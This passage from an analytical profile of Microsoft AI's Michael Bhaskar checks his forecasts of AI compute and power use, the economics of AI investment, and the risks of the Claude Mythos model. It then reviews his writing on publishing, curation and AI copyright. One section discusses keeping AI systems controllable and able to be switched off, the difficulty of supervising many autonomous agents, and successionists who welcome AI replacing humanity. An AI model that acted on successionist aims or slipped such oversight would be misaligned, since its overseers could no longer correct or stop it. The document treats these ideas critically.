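effective compute = training compute × efficiency gain from better software

If better software halves the compute needed for a given result, effective compute doubles with no new chips. Suleyman cites research that this halving happens about every eight months, which is the central estimate in Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*. At that pace, software multiplies effective compute by 2.8 a year. Training compute grows fivefold a year, so the two together multiply effective compute by 14 a year, the rate the forecast requires. Suleyman doesn't show his working, but the thousandfold figure follows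 if both trends continue.

The stock of physical chips grows far more slowly. It roughly tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

| What grows | Rate per year | Increase from May 2026 to end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| World stock of AI compute, at its 2025 rate | 3× | just under 20× |
| Compute in a leading training run | 5× | nearly 70× |
| Effective compute, with software gains of 2.8× a year | 14× | about 1,000× |

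Bhaskar's version is therefore more than fifty times too high. Even AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario known for expecting very fast progress, projects that the world's AI compute will grow only 2.25-fold a year. Suleyman's version is defensible but uncertain, because nobody can measure software progress well. Epoch AI's author estimates that progress at about tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent range from 2 to 50. If training compute also kept growing fivefold a year, that range would imply a total rise of between 400-fold and two-millionfold over the same period.

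Growth in training compute may also slow. OpenAI and Anthropic have expanded partly by taking a larger share of the world's chips, and at the end of 2025 they probably used 15 to 20 per cent of those in operation. Epoch AI calculates that once they have most of the chips, increasing compute fourfold a year would require investment to more than double annually, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. That would be feasible only if AI were already speeding up the whole economy.

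### Two hundred gigawatts

Bhaskar said that by 2030 the industry could be bringing 200 gigawatts of AI compute online, which he compared to the annual electricity of Britain, France, Germany and Italy. He argued that if this happens, AI must by then be as capable as any white-collar worker or even a whole company, because otherwise nobody would pay for the construction.

The comparison is sound. A constant draw of 200 gigawatts uses about 1,750 terawatt-hours a year, and the four countries together consumed about 1,630 in 2025. The new data centres would match that consumption by running at about 93 per cent of full power all year. Suleyman's article compares the 200 gigawatts with the four countries' *peak* use, which is less accurate because their average draw is about 186 gigawatts and their peak is well above that.

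Bhaskar called 200 gigawatts the "absolute cap" on what could be built, and named silicon wafers and the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print advanced chips as the bottlenecks. The chip analyst Dylan Patel had discussed the same limits on the Dwarkesh Podcast in March, and Kandek (2026) wrote up the arithmetic on a personal blog. Making a gigawatt of Nvidia's next-generation chips takes about 3.5 of these machines a full year. Some 300 are in use, and their only manufacturer, ASML, ships about 70 a year and may reach a little over 100 a year by 2030. That would bring the total to roughly 700, enough for 200 gigawatts a year if all of them made AI chips rather than chips for phones or laptops.

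The International Energy Agency expects much less. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, it projects that electricity use by all the world's data centres, for AI and everything else, will rise from 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 to 950 in 2030. A single year's additions at Bhaskar's ceiling would need nearly twice that 2030 total. The agency thinks shortages of chips, grid connections and capital have made the more aggressive scenarios less likely before 2030, though it sees more room for growth afterwards.

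Construction is also weaker evidence of AI capability than Bhaskar made it sound, because companies build on what they expect to earn. In the late 1990s telecoms firms laid huge amounts of optical fibre for traffic that took years to arrive, and several went bankrupt before it did. Bhaskar's partial answer was that ASML and the chip manufacturer TSMC are cautious firms with no record of overbuilding. There was real demand in the spring of 2026, when he described colleagues running out of their computing allowance halfway through a project. Epoch AI estimated that the hourly price of GPUs rose by about 30 per cent that year.

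### Two industrial revolutions at once

Miedema said the largest cloud companies planned to invest more than $700 billion in 2026, including $190 billion from Microsoft, and asked whether the investment would pay off. Bhaskar replied that business has been through at most three comparable upheavals: the original industrial revolution, the later one built on electricity and cars, and the arrival of computers and the internet. He said AI may equal the first two combined. He argued that human intelligence produced everything else in the economy, so a technology that makes intelligence cheap and plentiful should affect every industry at once. He said it would be "a bit of a dereliction of duty" for a large technology company to sit this out.

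He supported the comparison with a much more modest scenario. If AI only returned productivity growth to its rate in the second half of the twentieth century, he said, the world would gain an extra $100 trillion of output every year. Starting from today's $120 trillion, raising growth from 2 to 2.5 per cent a year would add some $90 trillion in the fiftieth year, so his figure is reasonable for the end of that period but not for earlier years. The extra half a percentage point would restore an earlier growth rate, which is far less than two industrial revolutions. But slow growth doesn't rule out a deep transformation, since British income per head rose by well under 1 per cent a year during the classic decades of the first Industrial Revolution.

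Bhaskar dealt only briefly with who will receive the money, which investors need to know. He said that if Microsoft captures "a small but reasonable portion" of its customers' gains, the spending "definitely pays off". That seems hard to reconcile with the free-rider problem he had described in *Human Frontiers*. He may be right about the size of the change and still be wrong about the return. Many people who bought British railway shares in the 1840s lost money, even though railways did change the country.

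### Asymmetry and Claude Mythos

Bhaskar told the investors that the risks of AI run from "brain rot" to the end of humanity and that all of them are real, though he supports the technology. Miedema asked mainly about asymmetry, the power a technology gives individuals and small groups to do what once took a large organisation. Bhaskar said AI is a "power booster" for anyone with access to a model, so it amplifies good and bad projects alike.

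His example was Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic had released only to a small group of technology companies because it was so good at finding security flaws. Some people suspected hype, but Bhaskar said the danger was "definitely real". He said one company, whose name he could not remember, had issued ten times as many bug fixes in the month after it got access, and concluded that Mythos had found ten times as many vulnerabilities. That does not quite follow, since engineers with a new tool may also clear a backlog or fix flaws they had previously considered too minor. Readers also can't check the number without the company's name.

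The bug fixes explain why Bhaskar approved of the way Anthropic released the model. Attackers and defenders can both use it to find flaws, so giving defenders a head start lets them repair those flaws first. He thought this kind of staged release and AI-assisted defence were "probably the only two things we can do". The head start most helps large companies with staff to act on it, and it doesn't help a hospital running ten-year-old software if nobody there installs the repairs.

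Miedema then asked about a prediction, which he attributed to Sundar Pichai of Alphabet and the investor Marc Andreessen, that much more secure software would follow a period of chaos. Bhaskar found it plausible. He hoped responsible laboratories could stay far enough ahead to lessen the chaos, but worried that somebody would steal a powerful model or that an openly released one would be more capable than expected. He mentioned that some people had already gained unapproved access to Mythos. These worries led him to a third remedy, "a bit of regulation". He said nobody should be able to release a dangerous model without a prior check, and praised Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart for examining models before release. He didn't say who should have the power to stop a release if a model failed the check, or how the rule would apply to developers in other countries.

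His worry about open models was realistic. In May 2026 Epoch AI judged that openly released models such as DeepSeek's were not far behind the leading ones, and the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls severalfold each year. A capability that only the richest laboratories can build one year may therefore soon appear in a model that anyone can download, and downloaded copies cannot be recalled.

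### Humanist superintelligence

Miedema ended by asking about humanist superintelligence, Microsoft AI's proposal for very capable AI that stays under human control. Bhaskar said he believes other companies are building a system that would be better than all of humanity combined at nearly every cognitive task and free to act alone, and he asked why anybody would want that. Microsoft's alternative would be superhuman in one domain, such as medicine, energy or even music, but it might have no internet access or autonomy, and people could always change it or turn it off. He called this common sense and thought most ordinary people would agree.

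He contrasted it with motives he had found in his research. Some people in AI hope to merge with machines or upload their minds, and some want to understand the mysteries of the universe. A few are "outright successionists", who believe they are building the species that will replace humanity and that people should accept their end. Bhaskar rejects this. He said developers should build AI only because it improves human lives, "and if we can't be sure of that, we should reject it". Taken literally, that standard would rule out almost any new technology, including Microsoft's, because nobody can be sure beforehand that it will improve lives.

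The proposal comes from Suleyman (2025), who announced it that November in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*. He described systems that "tend towards the domain specific", with real restrictions on autonomy. His best example was Microsoft's diagnostic system, which solved 85 per cent of a medical journal's hardest published cases, while doctors managed about 20 per cent at most. Bhaskar's version is stricter in places and includes cutting off the internet, which Suleyman's statement does not mention. It is also narrower, since the first application on Suleyman's list is a very general one, an AI companion that helps everyone learn, act and be productive.

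Suleyman concedes in his statement that a limited system does little good if a competitor builds an unlimited one. He calls this a "collective action problem", since less safe systems might develop faster and operate more freely, and says that overcoming it will take coordination among companies and governments, starting with openness about what each is trying to build. This is candid, but it rests on the hope that others will cooperate. Bhaskar did not raise the problem in Edinburgh, although he had been asking since 2022 who the "we" that controls technology is supposed to be. His case for spending makes the problem harder, because if falling behind would be "a colossal mistake", as he told the investors, the same reasoning weighs against any limit that slows Microsoft down.

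The best defence of the proposal is that it might not slow Microsoft down much. If specialised systems deliver most of the benefits, as Bhaskar expects, rivals have less to gain from removing the limits. Microsoft's agreement with the Mayo Clinic to build a healthcare model, which Suleyman announced in June 2026, is a fair test of this.

Bhaskar's own forecast for 2030 fits badly with the narrow vision. A system as capable as any white-collar worker, or as a company, has to move between contracts, budgets and difficult customers, and it can't do much of that without autonomy or a connection to the outside world. Suleyman's expectations are similar. In his April article he looks forward to agents that negotiate contracts and work on projects for months. In February he told the Financial Times that AI would take over white-collar work within 12 to 18 months, a forecast the University of Technology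 Sydney (UTS, 2026) treated as hype. In June he also announced a general reasoning model and a coding agent.

Neither man has answered this objection directly. They could say that AI may be general up to the human level as long as it is superhuman only in particular fields, and Suleyman does distinguish AGI, which matches people, from superintelligence, which far exceeds them. But a thousand human-level AIs running around the clock would be hard to supervise, even if none was superhuman at anything. Or they could build the company out of many specialist AIs, each with its own limits, but something has to coordinate them. If people do it, the system is less capable than a company. If another AI does it, that AI needs the breadth and autonomy the proposal was meant to avoid.

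Keeping a system narrow mainly protects people against losing control of it, and does much less about asymmetry. Mythos alarmed Bhaskar because of its skill in a single domain. A system that knew only biology, had no internet access and obeyed every instruction could still be dangerous if its user wanted to make a disease, and an off switch would help only if the person controlling it wanted to use it.

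## His writing on publishing, selection and culture

Bhaskar's writing on publishing predates his work with Suleyman. In 2010, when e-books were spreading quickly, he began to ask what publishing is, according to University of the Arts London's *Michael Bhaskar, author of The Content Machine, defines publishing*. He thought publishers did much more than make something public, which is the traditional definition and something anyone with a website could do by then. In *The Content Machine* (2013), he tried to explain what else publishers do.

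### Filtering, framing and amplifying

*Filtering, Framing, Amplifying* (Bhaskar, 2014), a short summary of the book, divides publishing into three activities. Filtering means choosing which works to publish. Framing covers the form that carries a work, such as a printed book or a file, and everything that shapes what readers expect of it, such as the cover and the publisher's name. Amplification means making sure more people come across the work than otherwise would.

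He thinks publishers have always done these things, but that the internet has changed how they do them. When paper and printing were expensive, a publisher's decision brought a book into existence, and getting it into shops did much to amplify it. Online, the text often exists already, and a listing on Amazon achieves little if nobody looks at it. The publisher's choice now makes a work noteworthy, and marketing matters more because attention is scarce.

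Andy Weir's novel *The Martian* fits this account well. Weir first posted it free on his website, then sold it on Amazon for 99 cents. Crown, part of Random House, picked it out, reissued it in hardback in 2014, and promoted it until it became a bestseller. But readers had already done much of the filtering by buying tens of thousands of copies. Nobody can know how far the book would have spread without Crown, which makes amplification hard to measure. The definition of amplification is also very broad, since a teacher who assigns a novel to a class amplifies it too.

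### Why selection gains value

Bhaskar expanded the idea of filtering into a claim about the whole economy. He defines curation as selecting and arranging things to add value where there are too many of them. In *Curation* (2016), he argues that producing more information no longer gives a company an advantage, and that Apple, Netflix and Amazon grew by offering customers better-chosen options. His example from books, quoted in BookMachine's *The business of books* (2016), is that publishers release a million new titles in English every year, and perhaps another million appear unofficially. Someone who reads a book a week for fifty years will finish 2,600, or about one in 385 of a single year's official titles.

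A small example shows why selection gains value:

value of selection = quality of the chosen book − average quality of all the books

Bhaskar is right that selection becomes more valuable as supply grows, but readers gain only if some of the new books are better than the best of the old ones. Suppose a shop has ten novels that average 5 out of 10, and the best scores 9. A customer who picks at random can expect a 5, so a perfect adviser adds 4 points. If the shop then stocks ninety bad novels that score 1 each, the average falls to 1.4 and the adviser adds 7.6 points, but the customer still goes home with the same book.

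It is also unclear who profits from the extra value. Once a company has built a recommendation system, each further recommendation costs it almost nothing, so good selection can be very useful to readers and still bring publishers little money. Bhaskar's three companies are imperfect evidence, because Amazon also grew through low prices and fast delivery, and Netflix spends billions of dollars a year making and licensing programmes.

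### Eight thought experiments

In 2019 Bhaskar considered what would happen if machines produced the books. Bhaskar and Phillips, in *The Future of Publishing*, a chapter of the *Oxford Handbook of Publishing*, note that forecasts about the industry have a poor record, and offer eight thought experiments instead. They stress that none is a prediction. Two involve AI: in one it writes books to suit each reader's taste, and in the other it translates them on demand. The remaining six concern changes in business and habits:

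- famous authors publish their own work
- books disappear from daily life
- publishing becomes a pure service with no product left over
- e-books are free and print costs five times as much
- all bookselling moves online
- analogue formats revive

The experiment with AI authors poses the greatest challenge to Bhaskar's theory. If a system writes one book for one reader, a publisher has nothing to select and no wider audience to reach. The thriller writer Gregg Hurwitz later gave a reason to doubt that readers would accept such books. According to Pace University's publishing blog, he argued at a 2023 conference that personalised content would isolate people, who need a sense of community.

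Bhaskar was already giving talks on the subject. A list of his engagements, *Michael Bhaskar Talks etc*, includes "Will machines take all the writing jobs?" at Google's London academy on 15 February 2019, the day after OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2.

### GPT-3 and the publishers

His fullest comments on AI and books come from a November 2021 interview with the novelist Joanna Penn on her podcast The Creative Penn. He called GPT-3 "a true existential-level event for publishers", and was astonished that so few of them were thinking about it. He said publishers had taken e-books seriously because they had watched music revenues collapse. Once they had survived the shift to e-books, they stopped employing people like him to think about the next change. They also couldn't compete with technology companies for AI specialists, so he expected them to stay behind while more nimble authors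 got ahead.

He was partly wrong about the neglect, which did not last. In September 2023, Catherine Weldon of Penguin Random House said she had been using AI for two years to forecast print runs and recommend books (Publishers Weekly, *Book Biz Fixtures Bullish on AI at PW's Webinar*). But those are forecasting tools, and Bhaskar was worried about machines that write. That same month, more than 400 people attended a conference on AI for independent publishers (The Bookseller, *AI dominates debate at IPG Autumn Conference*). The hostility has lasted longer. In May 2026, Penn asked a guest on The Creative Penn how he stayed optimistic when publishing seemed "so overwhelmingly negative" about AI.

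Bhaskar wanted an industry-wide agreement to state which text AI had generated, though he didn't want authors to avoid the tools. He thought books would make a good trial because authors and publishers control what goes into them. If it worked, news organisations and governments might copy it. The Alliance of Independent Authors added disclosure to its ethical statement. But Penn told him that she already knew authors, some with traditional publishers, who used AI without saying so, and that plagiarism checkers couldn't catch them because the text was new. A label therefore depends on the author's honesty. Bhaskar suggested that a blockchain, a shared record that is very hard to alter, might one day guarantee these declarations. Although it could show that nobody had changed a declaration, an author could still record a false one.

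He also predicted that AI narration of audiobooks would seem "completely unremarkable" within ten years, though listeners would still want celebrities and favourite narrators. Apple introduced AI-narrated audiobooks in 2023, and Amazon's Audible offered AI narration to publishers in 2025, so this forecast looks sound with five years left. He expected rights contracts to change last.

### What one book is worth to a model

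According to IBPA's *How AI Is Reshaping the Industry*, Bhaskar called AI "an earthquake moment" on a Publishers Weekly panel in September 2023. He said it would matter more than e-books because even the core work of publishing could now be automated. He advised managers to let their staff experiment, but to decide themselves which uses were proper and how the business should change.

On copyright, he called AI "an IP challenge without precedent" because nobody had agreed how to regulate it or share the money fairly, and a single book contributes almost nothing to a large model. A novel of 100,000 words comes to roughly 130,000 tokens, the pieces of text a language model processes. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens. If a developer set aside $1 billion for writers and divided it equally among those tokens, the novelist would receive less than $9.

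That calculation doesn't settle what a fair payment would be. A model would barely change without any one novel, but it would lose much of the best long-form writing available if every book were removed. Authors and publishers who bargain together can therefore ask for far more than the sum of what their works are worth separately.

Actual payments have been much higher than $9. In 2024 HarperCollins offered some authors $2,500 a title for a three-year licence to an AI company, reportedly Microsoft, where Bhaskar works. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, to settle a lawsuit over pirated copies. The judge in that case had already ruled that training on books was fair use, so the settlement was for the piracy and doesn't establish what training is worth.

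Bhaskar's list of engagements records five other talks on AI that autumn, including "AI and the Future of Publishing" at the Sharjah book fair on 29 October and "AI in Publishing" in London on 21 November. He seems to have said little in public about generative AI and books since he joined Microsoft. The Writing Platform's *MIX 2025 Call for Presentations* (2024) announced that he would appear in conversation at Bath Spa University on 2 July 2025, but his page on the MIX conference website, *Michael Bhaskar*, has only a biography. GSpeakers lists Wired, TIME, the Guardian and other outlets that have featured him or published his work, without distinguishing between the two.

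### Have the arts slowed down?

Bhaskar told Penn that he was excited by AI's potential to "reignite a new generation of ideas", and he thinks the arts need this as much as science does. On Hear This Idea in 2022 he said that musicians are producing more music than ever, and probably better music, but no revolutionary new kinds. He thinks the same of films, novels and philosophy. He contrasts this with the Paris premiere of Stravinsky's *The Rite of Spring* in 1913, where, by his account, people in evening dress threw seats at the orchestra. He found it almost inconceivable that a new musical form could cause such outrage now, and said most current music could have existed twenty years ago.

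A riot is a poor measure of musical novelty. Historians doubt the wilder stories about the premiere of The Rite of Spring, and the audience was upset by Vaslav Nijinsky's choreography as well as the score. When an orchestra played the music in Paris without dancers less than a year later, the crowd cheered Stravinsky. Shock also depends on what listeners are used to. People who grew up with punk may expect music to be abrasive, and anyone who hates a song on a streaming service can skip it. Bhaskar's work on curation suggests another reason music may cause less outrage now, since a service that selects music to suit each listener will rarely play them anything outrageous.

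Moorhouse wondered whether the whole complaint was nostalgia. Bhaskar denied it, and had said earlier in the interview that most things were probably worse in the past. Nostalgic people usually think the old music was better, and he doesn't. But people can also be nostalgic for novelty. They hear most styles for the first time when they are young, so later music may sound like a variation on what they already know.

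To separate the two explanations, researchers could play listeners too young to remember either period pairs of unfamiliar recordings made twenty years apart, and ask which was older. If the listeners could easily order recordings from 1962 and 1982 but had to guess with those from 2002 and 2022, nostalgia could not explain the difference. Bhaskar cited no evidence of this kind, so his claim about music remains a plausible impression.

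It may also be too early to judge. Jazz bands were making records by 1917 and hip hop began in the Bronx in the 1970s, but Moorhouse spoke of jazz "just becoming a thing" in the 1950s and gave hip hop in the 1990s as another example. If interested listeners date new forms decades late, people in 2022 could easily have missed one that began in 2010.

Bhaskar's theoretical explanation is that few of the endless ways to paint a canvas would change art history, and painters may already have used many of those. This is logically possible, but the set of works that could change art history isn't fixed, because each major work changes which works can matter next. Kazimir Malevich's *Black Square* would have meant very little in 1715, but it mattered in 1915 because painters had spent centuries depicting things.

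New tools create further possibilities. Video games have developed almost entirely since about 1970, when Bhaskar thinks the slowdown began, though he could reasonably include them in his exception for digital technology. Jungle music, which GSpeakers lists among his interests, developed in Britain in the early 1990s, when producers used digital samplers to chop and speed up old drum recordings.

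Bhaskar hopes AI will have a similar effect, and gives the board game Go as an example. He told Penn that after DeepMind's program beat the best human players, professionals adopted a freer, more creative style that nobody had considered in thousands of years of play. Go is a favourable case because players soon find out whether a strange move helps them win. A novelist who tries something equally strange with an AI may wait years for readers to decide whether it was any good.
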